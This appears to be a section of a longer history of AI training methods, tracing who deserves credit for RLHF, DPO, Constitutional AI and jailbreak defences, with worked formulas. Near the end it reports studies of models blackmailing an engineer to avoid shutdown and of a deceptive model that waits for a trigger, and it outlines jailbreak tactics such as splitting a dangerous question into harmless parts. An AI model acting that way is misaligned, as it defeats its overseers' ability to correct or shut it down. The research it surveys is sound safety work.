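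A technique has four stages of origin, and different people may lead at each one:

- Idea: someone describes the principle clearly enough for others to work on it.
- Working method: someone builds a complete system on that principle and shows that it learns.
- Demonstration at scale: someone shows that the method works, at an affordable cost, on the most advanced systems of the time.
- Deployment: a company puts the method into a product.

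The idea of RLHF took shape between 2009 and 2011, and small working systems existed by 2012. Researchers demonstrated it at scale on games and simulated robots in 2017, and on language models in 2019 and 2020. OpenAI deployed the method in 2022.

### How the method works

RLHF trains a policy, which is the rule an agent uses to choose its next action. For a language model, the policy is the model itself and the action is the text it writes.

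Christiano and colleagues started training by having people compare pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long. A person could prefer one clip, call the two equally good, or say that they could not compare them, in which case the team discarded the pair. The team asked for comparisons because people were much more consistent when choosing between two clips than when scoring each one.

The next step is to fit a reward model to those choices. The reward model assigns a number to each moment of a clip, and the numbers add up to a total for the clip. If the totals are $R_1$ and $R_2$, the predicted probability that a person prefers clip 1 is

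$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

This formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which is closely related to the Elo ratings used in chess. Suppose the rewards in clip 1 add up to 2 and those in clip 2 add up to 1. Then $e^2 \approx 7.39$ and $e^1 \approx 2.72$, so the predicted probability that the person prefers clip 1 is $7.39 / 10.11 \approx 0.73$. The loss, which measures how badly the model predicted the person's choice, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that choice. If the person preferred clip 1, the loss is $-\ln 0.73 \approx 0.31$, and if they preferred clip 2, it is $-\ln 0.27 \approx 1.31$. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the total loss over all comparisons.

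Only the difference between the totals matters, so totals of 12 and 11 would also give 0.73. Because the scale has no natural zero, the 2017 team shifted the rewards to average zero. The team also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the 0.73 to about 0.71 and limits the effect of a careless click on the model.

Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to earn more of the predicted reward. With language models, the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model makes the full reward

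$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi$ is the model being trained, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model it started from, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has made an answer ten times as likely, the penalty lowers its score by $0.1 \times \ln 10 \approx 0.23$.

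The 2017 team also tried collecting all the comparisons at the start of training. In the video game Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so its rallies went on indefinitely. The reward model had captured only part of the goal. Collecting comparisons throughout training gives people a chance to correct such behaviour when it appears.

### Preference learning before 2017

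The Bradley–Terry formula is much older than fine-tuning on human preferences. According to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023), Ernst Zermelo documented it in 1928, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952. Their work gave a way to turn comparisons into scores, but it did not involve training a machine to act on them.

In TAMER, which Knox and Stone (2009) described in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, trainers signalled approval or disapproval, for example with a button, and the agent chose the action it predicted they would approve of most. People without technical training could teach it two tasks with no programmed reward. Knox and Stone expected trainers to consider an action's later effects when judging it, so the agent didn't plan for the long term. The trainers rated the agent's behaviour but did not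 compare one behaviour with another.

Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag, at a French laboratory, added comparisons in 2011. They had robot swarms in mind, where the goal applies to the whole swarm and nobody knows what reward to give a single robot. *APRIL* (2012) describes a repeating loop that already contains all three steps of RLHF. The robot demonstrates a behaviour, and an expert says whether it is better than the best one so far. The program then updates a score of the form $\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{u}$, where $\mathbf{u}$ records how much time the robot spent in each kind of situation and $\mathbf{w}$ gives the weight of each kind, and looks for a behaviour likely to do better. On two small test problems, getting an underpowered car up a hill and planning cancer treatment, a couple of dozen comparisons were enough to produce a competent policy.

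In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012), Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli of Oregon State University replaced full demonstrations with pairs of short clips, which experts can judge more easily. In their bicycle-riding task, a clip lasted a few seconds. But their expert was a computer program that already had a good policy, so they did not show that the method worked with real people.

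Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace modern RLHF to this line of work, which its researchers called preference-based reinforcement learning. They credit two teams with introducing it independently in 2011, Akrour's and one led by Weiwei Cheng. The survey is not neutral on Cheng's share, because Eyke Hüllermeier, who co-wrote it, also worked with Cheng on Fürnkranz and colleagues' *Preference-based reinforcement learning* (2012), which set out a formal framework for the field. Wilson and colleagues objected that Cheng's 2011 method, which ranked individual actions by their payoffs, required the reward function in advance and that its agent did not consult an expert. Akrour's team therefore has the better claim to the idea of learning a goal from an expert's comparisons.

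These researchers gave practical reasons. Knox and Stone did not want a self-driving car to learn by crashing into barriers. Fürnkranz and colleagues observed that in many real tasks, numerical rewards are either unavailable or made up arbitrarily to suit the algorithm.

### What the 2017 paper added

Christiano and colleagues tested their method on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. The agents never saw the true reward, which the team used only to measure the agents' performance. On the robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. This result is tentative because the team did only one run per task with human feedback, and a team member made the comparisons for two of the tasks.

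The Atari results were mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. The agent never got past the first level of Q\*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. But in the racing game Enduro, it did better than the same kind of agent trained on the real score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking. The team also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task with no obvious reward function, using 900 comparisons that took a person less than an hour.

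The main obstacle had been the cost of paying people to rate the hundreds or thousands of hours of experience that agents of this kind need. With a reward model supplying the remaining ratings, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions. The team estimated that 5,000 comparisons for an Atari game would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing.

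Christiano and colleagues wrote that their algorithm follows "the same basic approach" as Akrour's 2012 and 2014 papers, and that their way of asking for feedback "closely follows" that of Wilson and colleagues. They chose which clips to show in a way similar to Christian Daniel's 2014 robotics paper, though their own tests found that this made performance worse on some tasks. They also thanked Olivier Pietquin and Bilal Piot for reading drafts. Pietquin and Piot had co-written a 2016 paper that Christiano and colleagues list in the same line of research, so the two groups were in contact as well as reading each other's work.

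They described their "key contribution" as scaling human feedback up to deep reinforcement learning, which uses large neural networks. Akrour's robots had at most four degrees of freedom (independent ways to move), and people had chosen by hand which features of the behaviour counted towards the score. The 2017 robots had dozens, and a neural network learned what to reward. Using shorter clips also helped the team collect about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour had, with less than ten times as much human time. Authors usually have reason to exaggerate their originality, so the team's modest account is good evidence that the basic idea was not theirs.

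The paper took its method mainly from academic machine learning, but its motive came partly from the alignment community. The introduction connects badly specified rewards to concerns about "misalignment between our values and the objectives of our RL systems", and cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, an essay by Russell, and *Concrete Problems*. It also gives an everyday example, a robot that scrambles eggs.

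Kaufmann and colleagues point out that the 2017 paper used the older academic term, preference-based reinforcement learning, and that "RLHF" came into use in papers from 2021 and 2022. The change of name probably made the earlier work easier to overlook, since a search for "RLHF" finds few papers from 2012.

### From game clips to ChatGPT

OpenAI then applied the method to language. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, asked people to choose the best of four continuations of a passage. After 5,000 choices, people preferred the fine-tuned model's text to the original model's 86% of the time. The task was narrow, since the text only had to be cheerful or vividly descriptive. When trained to summarize, the model mostly learned to copy whole sentences, perhaps because raters used copying as a quick sign of accuracy. According to Lambert,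 this paper established much of the vocabulary that developers still use.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, worked more closely with their labellers. People preferred their 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries of Reddit posts to the original human-written ones 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times larger that had only been trained to imitate human summaries. Some of the improvement came from the longer summaries that the models trained on feedback wrote. The paper gives "longer-term concerns" about misaligned AI as part of its motivation, but it traces the reward model to programs that learn to rank search results from users' ratings and clicks.

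The deployment stage began with InstructGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired 40 contractors to write and rank answers, mostly to prompts that OpenAI's customers had submitted. The contractors preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. InstructGPT also produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful ones, but it did no better on two tests of social bias. When OpenAI announced ChatGPT later that year, it said it had used the same methods with slight differences in data collection (quoted in Lambert).

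The alignment community has a strong claim to this period, because InstructGPT was a project of OpenAI's Alignment team and Christiano is an author of all four papers from 2017 to 2022. But the team also depended on GPT-3, on customers' prompts and on Proximal Policy Optimization, a general-purpose reinforcement learning algorithm that John Schulman and colleagues had developed at OpenAI.

### The parallel work on language

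Language-processing researchers were trying similar methods at the same time, and the OpenAI papers describe much of their work. As Ziegler and colleagues report, Khanh Nguyen and colleagues used reinforcement learning to improve translations in 2017, but simulated the human ratings by adding errors to an automatic score. In 2018 Julia Kreutzer and colleagues trained a translation system with a reward learned from real human judgements. In 2019 Natasha Jaques and colleagues trained a chatbot on preferences people revealed indirectly during conversations.

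The penalty for moving away from the starting model also came from Jaques. She and her colleagues used it in 2017 with rewards based on music theory, and again with the chatbot. Ziegler and colleagues adopted it and credited her. It is still a standard part of RLHF, so the 2017 work contributed something to the safeguards on today's chatbots.

Florian Böhm and colleagues came closest to OpenAI's method. In 2019 they trained a reward model on human ratings of 2,500 news summaries, then used reinforcement learning to train a system to write summaries that scored well. People preferred its summaries to those of a system trained on ROUGE, an automatic measure of how much a summary's wording overlaps with a reference summary. Ziegler and colleagues called this work concurrent with their own and said it examined the reward model in more detail. They themselves covered more tasks and fine-tuned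 a large pretrained language model for both the text generator and the reward model. Stiennon and colleagues said they followed both papers.

OpenAI's lead in language was therefore mostly a lead in scale. Academic researchers could build a reward model from human ratings and optimise against it, but they did not have GPT-3 or a stream of customers' prompts. This does not establish how much longer they would have needed without OpenAI.

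### Direct preference optimisation

In 2023, researchers at Stanford simplified the method. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fits the language model to the comparisons directly, without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning stage. It relies on a mathematical property of the penalised reward described above. The policy that maximises that reward multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

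$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

where $c(x)$ depends on the prompt but not on the answer. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so $c(x)$ cancels when both answers respond to the same prompt. The predicted probability that a person prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ then depends only on how far training has changed the likelihood of each.

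For example, suppose $\beta$ is 0.5, and training has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the other. The difference in reward is $0.5 \times (\ln 2 + \ln 2) = \ln 2$, so the predicted preference is $2/(2+1)$, or about 0.67. Further training raises this number by making the preferred answer more likely relative to the other.

DPO also had a gap between idea and demonstration. Lambert writes that the paper appeared in May 2023, but that no clearly influential model used the method until the autumn, when developers found that it needed a lower learning rate, meaning smaller adjustments at each step. Two open models, Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2, then made it popular. Lambert helped build both, so he is describing his own work, but the episode shows that a technique's success can depend heavily on a setting that the original paper got wrong for other people's models.

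DPO is a clear academic contribution to preference training. It also builds on the combination of comparisons and a penalty that OpenAI had used for language models, so academia and industry borrowed from each other.

### Preference training in 2025 and 2026

InstructGPT used comparisons on about 33,000 prompts. Tülu 3, from late 2024, used about a million preference pairs. Many developers now rely on AI feedback for these comparisons.

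Preference training has grown, but it no longer dominates the later stages of training. The newer method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether a mathematical answer is right or code works. The Chinese company DeepSeek used it for most of the reinforcement learning on R1, its 2025 reasoning model, and added preference reward models only in the last stage. Lambert now associates preference training mainly with style and qualities that are hard to measure, and verifiable rewards with skills such as mathematics.

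In 2026 several developers began training separate specialist models, then teaching a single model to reproduce their skills. Moonshot's Kimi K3 combined nine specialists, and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra combined more than ten. The leading American companies publish less about their methods, so outsiders can't tell how much of Claude's or GPT's behaviour still comes from human comparisons.

### Who leads at each stage

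The labels here describe the researchers as they were at the time.

| Stage | Date | Main work | Who leads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Idea | 2009–2011 | TAMER, then Akrour's comparisons | Academic machine learning |
| Working method | 2009–2012 | Knox and Stone; Akrour and colleagues; Wilson and colleagues | Academic machine learning |
| Demonstration at scale | 2017–2020 | Christiano and colleagues; Ziegler and colleagues; Stiennon and colleagues | Boundary-spanning researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind |
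| Deployment | 2022 | InstructGPT and ChatGPT | OpenAI, through its Alignment team and its product |

The academic lead is clearest for the idea, because Christiano and colleagues acknowledged it in their 2017 paper. It is a little weaker for the working method. Their list of earlier experiments with actual human feedback included TAMER but neither Akrour nor Wilson. If that list was complete, Christiano and colleagues were the first to combine comparisons, a learned reward and real people in one system, and would share the credit for the working method too.

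When the method was being scaled up, the researchers who worked across both communities had a large lead in games and simulated robotics. Their lead was smaller in language, where Böhm's team published a similar method in the same year as Ziegler's. Deployment depended on the Alignment team's research and on a company with a large model and paying customers. Neither research community could have supplied such a company alone.

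Anyone who says one community "invented RLHF" is choosing which stage matters most. A historian of ideas would probably choose the first stage and credit academic machine learning. Someone who wants to know why chatbots had this safeguard in 2022 has more reason to look at the third and fourth stages, where people worried about advanced AI did much of the work.

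## Recombining earlier ideas: AI feedback and Constitutional AI

RLHF depends on people to compare outputs, so a developer who wants a harmless model has to pay some of them to read harmful text. In *Constitutional AI*, published by Anthropic in December 2022, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues wrote a short list of principles and gave this part of the work to a language model, which judged answers against them.

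Almost every part of the method had appeared before, so any claim that it was an invention rests on how it combined them. Most techniques recombine earlier ideas, but one has a good claim to be new if nobody had combined those ideas that way before and the result does something that none of them did alone.

### One request through both phases

Bai and colleagues started with an assistant they had trained only to be helpful, so it would go along with most requests. In the paper's example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the assistant recommends an app. The researchers' program then adds an instruction to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in that answer, and the assistant writes that hacking someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be against the law. The program next adds an instruction to rewrite the answer, and the assistant now advises against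 the hack and warns of legal trouble.

The program did this four times for each request, each time picking one of 16 principles at random. It discarded the critiques and paired the original request with the revised answers. The team then trained a pretrained model on these pairs, along with ordinary helpful answers to keep it useful. The team used about 183,000 harmful requests. People had written 42,496 of them while trying to trick earlier models, and a language model generated the rest.

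In the second phase, the newly fine-tuned model writes two answers to the wifi request. A feedback model sees the conversation, the two answers labelled A and B, and one principle from a second set of 16. One of these asks which answer "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The probability $q$ that the feedback model gives to A becomes the label. If the reward model predicts a probability $P$ for A, its loss is

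$$-\,q \ln P - (1-q)\ln(1-P)$$

When a person chooses between the answers, $q$ is 1 or 0 and this is the ordinary RLHF loss. With a feedback model, $q$ can also lie between 0 and 1 to reflect uncertainty. If $q$ is 0.8, the loss is smallest when $P$ is 0.8, which under the Bradley–Terry formula means a gap of $\ln(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.39$ between the two rewards.

The team also had the feedback model write out its reasoning before choosing (chain-of-thought prompting). Its probabilities were then nearly always close to 0 or 1. A label of 0.99 would push the reward gap towards 4.6, and assistants trained on such labels gave more extreme answers. Bai and colleagues therefore restricted these chain-of-thought labels to between 0.4 and 0.6, which limits the gap to about 0.41.

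From there the training is the same as RLHF. The reward model learned from 182,831 AI comparisons about harm and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness. The list of principles was the only human oversight for judgements about harm, but not for those about helpfulness. The paper's abstract omits this distinction and describes the list as the only human oversight.

### What the human raters found

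Crowdworkers chatted with two models at a time and chose the better answer, about 8,100 times for harmlessness and 10,300 times for helpfulness. They rated the new models significantly more harmless than models trained on human labels for harm. The new models hardly ever evaded questions, and they explained their objections to sensitive requests, which Anthropic's earlier assistant had often met with a stock refusal.

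Part of this advantage came from a change in the instructions. Bai and colleagues told the raters to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. They had trained the comparison model on older data from workers who chose answers only for harmlessness, and so probably rewarded evasion. Retraining that model on new human labels would have been a fairer test.

Too much training produced a different fault, in which the model scolded users or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Using more principles did not improve the harmlessness scores of the revised answers. Large models did about as well when they skipped the critique and went straight to the revision. The critiques were often inaccurate, but the team kept them because they might make the model's reasoning easier to follow.

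### What came from alignment research

Bai and colleagues' first stated motive was to study how AI systems could help supervise other AI systems, including ones more capable than people. Several alignment researchers had proposed ways to do this in 2018. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) described iterated amplification in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. In this method, a person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones for copies of the model to answer. The model then learns to produce the combined answer by itself, which makes it a better helper in the next round. The team tested this on five artificial tasks, such as finding distances in a network, with a hand-written program in place of the person. They acknowledged that the method closely resembled Expert Iteration and AlphaZero, which had mastered board games through a similar loop, so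 the idea also had roots in mainstream machine learning.

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei instead proposed a contest in which AI systems argue and look for holes in each other's arguments until a person can tell which one is right. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Leike, Krueger and colleagues at DeepMind suggested recursive reward modelling, in which assistants trained on easier tasks help a person judge harder ones. Someone training a model to write fantasy novels, for example, might rely on assistants that summarise the plot and check the grammar. Leike and his colleagues described their scheme as a kind of iterated amplification.

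OpenAI researchers built something closer to Constitutional AI in June 2022. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a model on human-written critiques to criticise summaries. With the model's help, people found about 50% more flaws. Large models, but not small ones, could also use their own critiques to improve their summaries.

In all of these schemes, a person has the final say on what counts as a good answer. Constitutional AI has the same purpose, but no person judges whether individual answers are harmful. Apart from assisted critique, these proposals influenced why it was developed more than how it works.

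### What came from language and ethics research

Other researchers had tried to train written values into language models because of harms that were already visible, such as racist text. For *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* (2021), Solaiman and Dennison, then at OpenAI, wrote position statements on sensitive topics, such as that a model should oppose unhealthy standards of beauty. They hired a professional writer to write answers that fit these positions. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on only 80 questions and answers made its output less toxic and closer to the positions, according to human raters, and the effect was greatest in the largest models.

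DeepMind's Sparrow, a chatbot that looks up evidence for its answers, came out three months before Constitutional AI. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), Glaese, McAleese and colleagues gave it 23 plain-language rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice". They took many of the rules from published classifications of online abuse and other harms, and consulted a lawyer on some of them. Participants tried to make Sparrow break one rule at a time, then reported whether they had succeeded. The team trained a reward model to predict those reports, and after reinforcement learning Sparrow broke the targeted rule in 8% of attempts. They thought the rules would need a lot more work before use in a product.

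Both phases of Constitutional AI also assume that a language model can recognise a moral problem. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) had tested this in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, using more than 130,000 examples about justice, duty, character and everyday morality. The models of the time did poorly, but well enough for the team to suggest using models' moral knowledge to steer chatbots. The paper is about machine ethics, but several of its authors belonged to both communities, and one test scenario alludes to Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine that turns everything into paperclips. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) reported a related experiment called Delphi.

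The remaining ingredients, self-training and distillation, are general machine-learning methods. In self-training, a model learns from labels or answers it produced itself. In distillation, one model learns to reproduce another's outputs, as the reward model does here with the feedback model's choices.

### Influence and resemblance

An earlier paper may resemble later work without having influenced it. The table therefore separates earlier work that Bai and colleagues acknowledged drawing on from earlier work that a reader might later notice is similar.

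| Ingredient | Earlier work | Evidence of a link |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amplification and debate | Christiano and colleagues; *AI safety via debate* | Bai and colleagues cite both and thank Christiano for discussions; Amodei co-wrote all three papers |
| Recursive reward modelling | Leike and colleagues | No citation; a possible indirect link through Saunders and colleagues, who cite it and worked with Leike |
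| Assisted critique | Saunders and colleagues | Bai and colleagues call the method "very similar" to their first phase |
| Rule-based dialogue safety | Glaese and colleagues | Bai and colleagues note "some commonality"; Maja Trebacz, a lead author on Sparrow, commented on their draft |
| Value-targeted datasets | Solaiman and Dennison | Bai and colleagues reuse the test questions but state no debt for the method |
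| Machine moral judgement | Hendrycks and colleagues; *Can Machines Learn Morality?* | No citation of either |
| Self-training | Huang and colleagues (2022) | Bai and colleagues cite it as recent work on self-supervision |
| Distillation | Long-standing practice | Bai and colleagues use the word without citing a source |

Machine moral judgement is the clearest case of mere resemblance. The principle about a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" resembles the virtue ethics in Hendrycks's dataset, where the right act is what a virtuous person would do. Any philosophy student would know that idea, so the likeness is weak evidence of borrowing. A missing citation is also weak evidence that an idea wasn't borrowed, because researchers stop citing methods that everyone in the field uses, as probably happened with distillation.

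Constitutional AI passes the test for a new technique because Bai and colleagues used a model in roles that earlier work had given to people. Sparrow used human judges with written rules, Saunders and colleagues used them with model critiques, and Solaiman and Dennison combined written values with a human author. Replacing people with a model let a developer change what the model treated as harmful by editing a sentence, without collecting new labels. Most of the novelty is in the second phase, since Bai and colleagues acknowledged close precedents for the first, including work on language feedback by Jérémy Scheurer, Ethan Perez and colleagues and a 2021 language-processing paper by Jieyu Zhao and colleagues.

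According to the paper's contribution statement, Jared Kaplan came up with the main ideas and developed them with his Anthropic colleagues Amanda Askell, Saurav Kadavath and Yuntao Bai. The earlier ideas they combined came from both communities, but the alignment community gets the credit for combining them if Anthropic counts as an alignment employer.

### AI feedback without a constitution

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google directly compared human and AI labels for the same task, which Bai and colleagues had not done. They credited Bai's team with the first attempt at reinforcement learning from AI feedback. They left out the critiques and revisions, and asked a large model which of two answers was better, sometimes with detailed rating instructions. Because models tend to favour an answer for its position, the researchers asked twice, with the order reversed,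 and averaged the results.

| Result, as judged by people | AI feedback | Human feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preferred to the starting model's summaries | 71% | 73% |
| Preferred to the starting model's helpful replies | 63% | 64% |
| Harmless replies (starting model: 64%) | 88% | 76% |

The differences between 71% and 73%, and between 63% and 64%, were not statistically significant. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. The labelling model was much larger than the model being trained, so some of the improvement could have come from the small model learning from a better one. But when they used a labelling model of the same small size for the summary task, people still preferred the trained model's summaries to the starting model's 68% of the time.

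They also tried training without a reward model. For each answer, the labeller assigned a probability to every score from 1 to 10, and the team used the probability-weighted average score as the reward. For helpful replies, the labeller was the same model that the training started from. People preferred the trained version to the original 66% of the time, so the model had improved with its own judgements as the only feedback.

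AI feedback therefore works without a constitution, and the two deserve separate credit. AI feedback has also spread further. Lambert describes how developers adapted this use of a model as a judge to evaluate models and to reward answers that no program can check, using written scoring guides.

### Later training on written principles

The constitution Anthropic published for Claude in 2023 took material from the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service, so some of its content came from neither research community. Other developers have adopted the approach. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) reports that the Swiss AI Initiative aligned its Apertus model with principles based on Swiss constitutional values. The paper also warns that the method can make models less helpful and badly degrade small ones.

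OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment in December 2024 for its reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The method teaches a model the text of OpenAI's safety policies and trains it to work out how they apply to each request. A judge model that can see the policies supplies the reward. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) observes that this seems to extend the kind of feedback used in Constitutional AI to reasoning models. Anthropic's 2022 assistant, however, learned only from answers and preferences shaped by its principles, and did not have to consult those principles when it replied.

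Anthropic's current constitution, from January 2026, is much longer than the 2022 list. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, put it at over 35,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Askell wrote most of it, and Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher formerly at Open Philanthropy, wrote significant parts. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reported that Anthropic uses the constitution to generate training data and rank responses. Azar also reported that it relies more on reasoning from principles than on rigid rules, though it keeps a few absolute bans, such as on helping with biological weapons. Bai and colleagues had chosen their principles ad hoc and hoped that a wider group would revise them. *Living constitutions* (2026) proposes a process for such revision that draws on political theory and citizen science.

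Written principles are most useful if the behaviour they produce carries over to situations not covered in training. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic using fictional scenarios that tempt a model to do wrong, for example by blackmailing an engineer who is about to shut it down. Claude Sonnet 4 did wrong 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well lowered the rate only to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and it fell to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

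A very different dataset matched that last result with 3 million tokens instead of 85 million. Its users ask for advice on their own ethical dilemmas, and Claude's answers follow the constitution. The model trained on this advice also did better on a broader set of alignment tests than the models trained on the tempting scenarios. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefits of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

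Kutasov and colleagues concluded that teaching a model the reasons for good behaviour works better than showing it the behaviour alone. They tested a limited set of scenarios, mostly on small and mid-sized Claude models, and could not fully explain why some of the methods worked.

Their most effective step closely resembles the first phase of Constitutional AI. To produce the advice data, Claude reviewed each draft answer against the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote it. Without this step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%, almost as high as with no training. In 2022, Bai and colleagues had found that large models could skip the critique, but they always kept the revision. Of the parts of the original method, revision now has the strongest evidence, and it also has the closest precedents that they acknowledged.

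## Reusing a known problem: robustness against jailbreaks

Users can still disguise a forbidden request when a model has been trained on written principles. Before developers met this problem in chatbots, academic researchers had spent years on a similar one, in which a tiny, deliberate change to a photograph makes a network misidentify it. The similarity doesn't settle who deserves credit for the defence, because the earlier research may have supplied the defence itself or may only have described the attacker and worked out how to test defences fairly.

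### Small changes to images

Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that they could reliably find altered images that a deep network misclassified. Researchers call these images adversarial examples. On some datasets, people could not tell them from the originals. Networks with different designs and different training data often misclassified the same altered image. Szegedy's team guessed that adversarial examples are extremely rare but lie close to almost every ordinary image, much as rational numbers lie among the real numbers.

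A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offered a simpler explanation. Suppose a classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker shifts every pixel by a small amount $\epsilon$, in whichever direction raises the total. With $n$ pixels and weights of average size $m$, the total rises by $\epsilon m n$. If there are 10,000 pixels, the average size of the weights is 0.1 and each pixel moves by 0.01, the total rises by 10, although no pixel has changed noticeably.

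Goodfellow and his co-authors found that the same trick works on neural networks, which are more complicated. Because it takes only one step of calculation, they could produce new adversarial examples throughout training and teach the network to classify them correctly, a method called adversarial training. On handwritten digits, this cut the error rate on adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. When the network was still wrong, its average confidence was 81.4%.

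Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned this into a precise problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

Here $x$ is an image from the data $D$, $y$ is its correct label, and $\theta$ is the network's parameters. The attacker adds a change $\delta$ from a set $S$ of allowed changes, such as those that alter each pixel's value by at most a fixed amount. $L$ is the loss, which is high when the network is wrong. The developer looks for the parameters that give the lowest average loss when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every image.

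Mądry's team approximated the attacker by changing the image in many small steps that each raised the loss, and pulled the image back whenever it left $S$. Their best network for digits still classified more than 89% of images correctly under the strongest attacks they tried, but only 46% on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs. They traced this kind of formula to Abraham Wald's much older work in robust optimisation, so academic machine learning had also borrowed the idea.

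The same year, *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (Kolter and Wong, 2017) gave a method guaranteed to detect every adversarial example within a fixed limit, although it also flags some non-adversarial images. Both approaches depend on that limit, and neither offers a guarantee against changes outside $S$.

### What changes when the input is text

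Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position* that chatbot developers have trouble filling in almost every part of Mądry's formula. The loss $L$ needs a definition of failure, but harmful text has no formal definition. Researchers usually use another language model to judge the answers, and many of these models classify any answer that isn't a refusal, even a useless one, as a successful attack.

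The set $S$ is a bigger problem. For images, it made sense to limit the size of the change, because replacing a cat with a dog and getting the answer "dog" is not an attack. But a developer who wants a model never to explain how to make a weapon has to consider every possible text. The worst input is also harder to find. An attacker can adjust a pixel gradually but has to swap whole words, so automatic searches often do little better than random guessing, and people still find many of the strongest attacks by hand. Rando and his co-authors see little hope of principled defences under these conditions.

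They also discuss the opposite view, that jailbreaks are the easier problem. On this view, an image classifier must keep recognising guacamole while never mistaking a cat for it, whereas a chatbot only has to never produce certain content. They reply that an attacker can split a dangerous question into harmless ones, so "never" is difficult to define or check. This is a serious difficulty, but some defences are still better than others, since forcing attackers to work in small pieces slows them down and reduces their accuracy.

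Researchers had questioned whether attacks should be limited to small input changes before chatbots made that limit untenable. In 2018, Ian Goodfellow and Nicholas Carlini wrote a paper on unrestricted adversarial examples with Paul Christiano, Catherine Olsson and others. The move to arbitrary inputs was therefore partly joint work by the two communities.

### Worst-case behaviour as an alignment problem

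Christiano's interest came from a different worry, that a powerful AI system might do irreversible damage in a single failure, so good average behaviour would not be enough. He suggested training an adversary to search for inputs on which the model behaves unacceptably, then penalising the model for that behaviour. He did not present this method, adversarial training, as his own invention.

Evan Hubinger developed the proposal in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, during research at OpenAI under Christiano's guidance. Hubinger considered a model that behaves well only until it sees a signal that training is over. The signal could be the factors of a 617-digit number that nobody had yet factored. No adversary could produce those factors during training, but someone might publish them later. Hubinger therefore followed Christiano in letting the adversary describe an input,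 such as "an input that contains the factors", without constructing it. Another model would then estimate whether the model being trained would misbehave on such an input.

Hubinger's proposal deals with a model that may be deceiving its developers, whereas a jailbreak defence protects the model from users who try to deceive it. The mathematics is similar, but defending against users requires little of what Hubinger adds. DeepMind (2019) described a programme closer to ordinary engineering, with adversarial testing, robust learning and formal verification as ways to remove "bugs" from learned systems. *AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems* adds that reward models also need to be robust, since a model in training may exploit their weaknesses.

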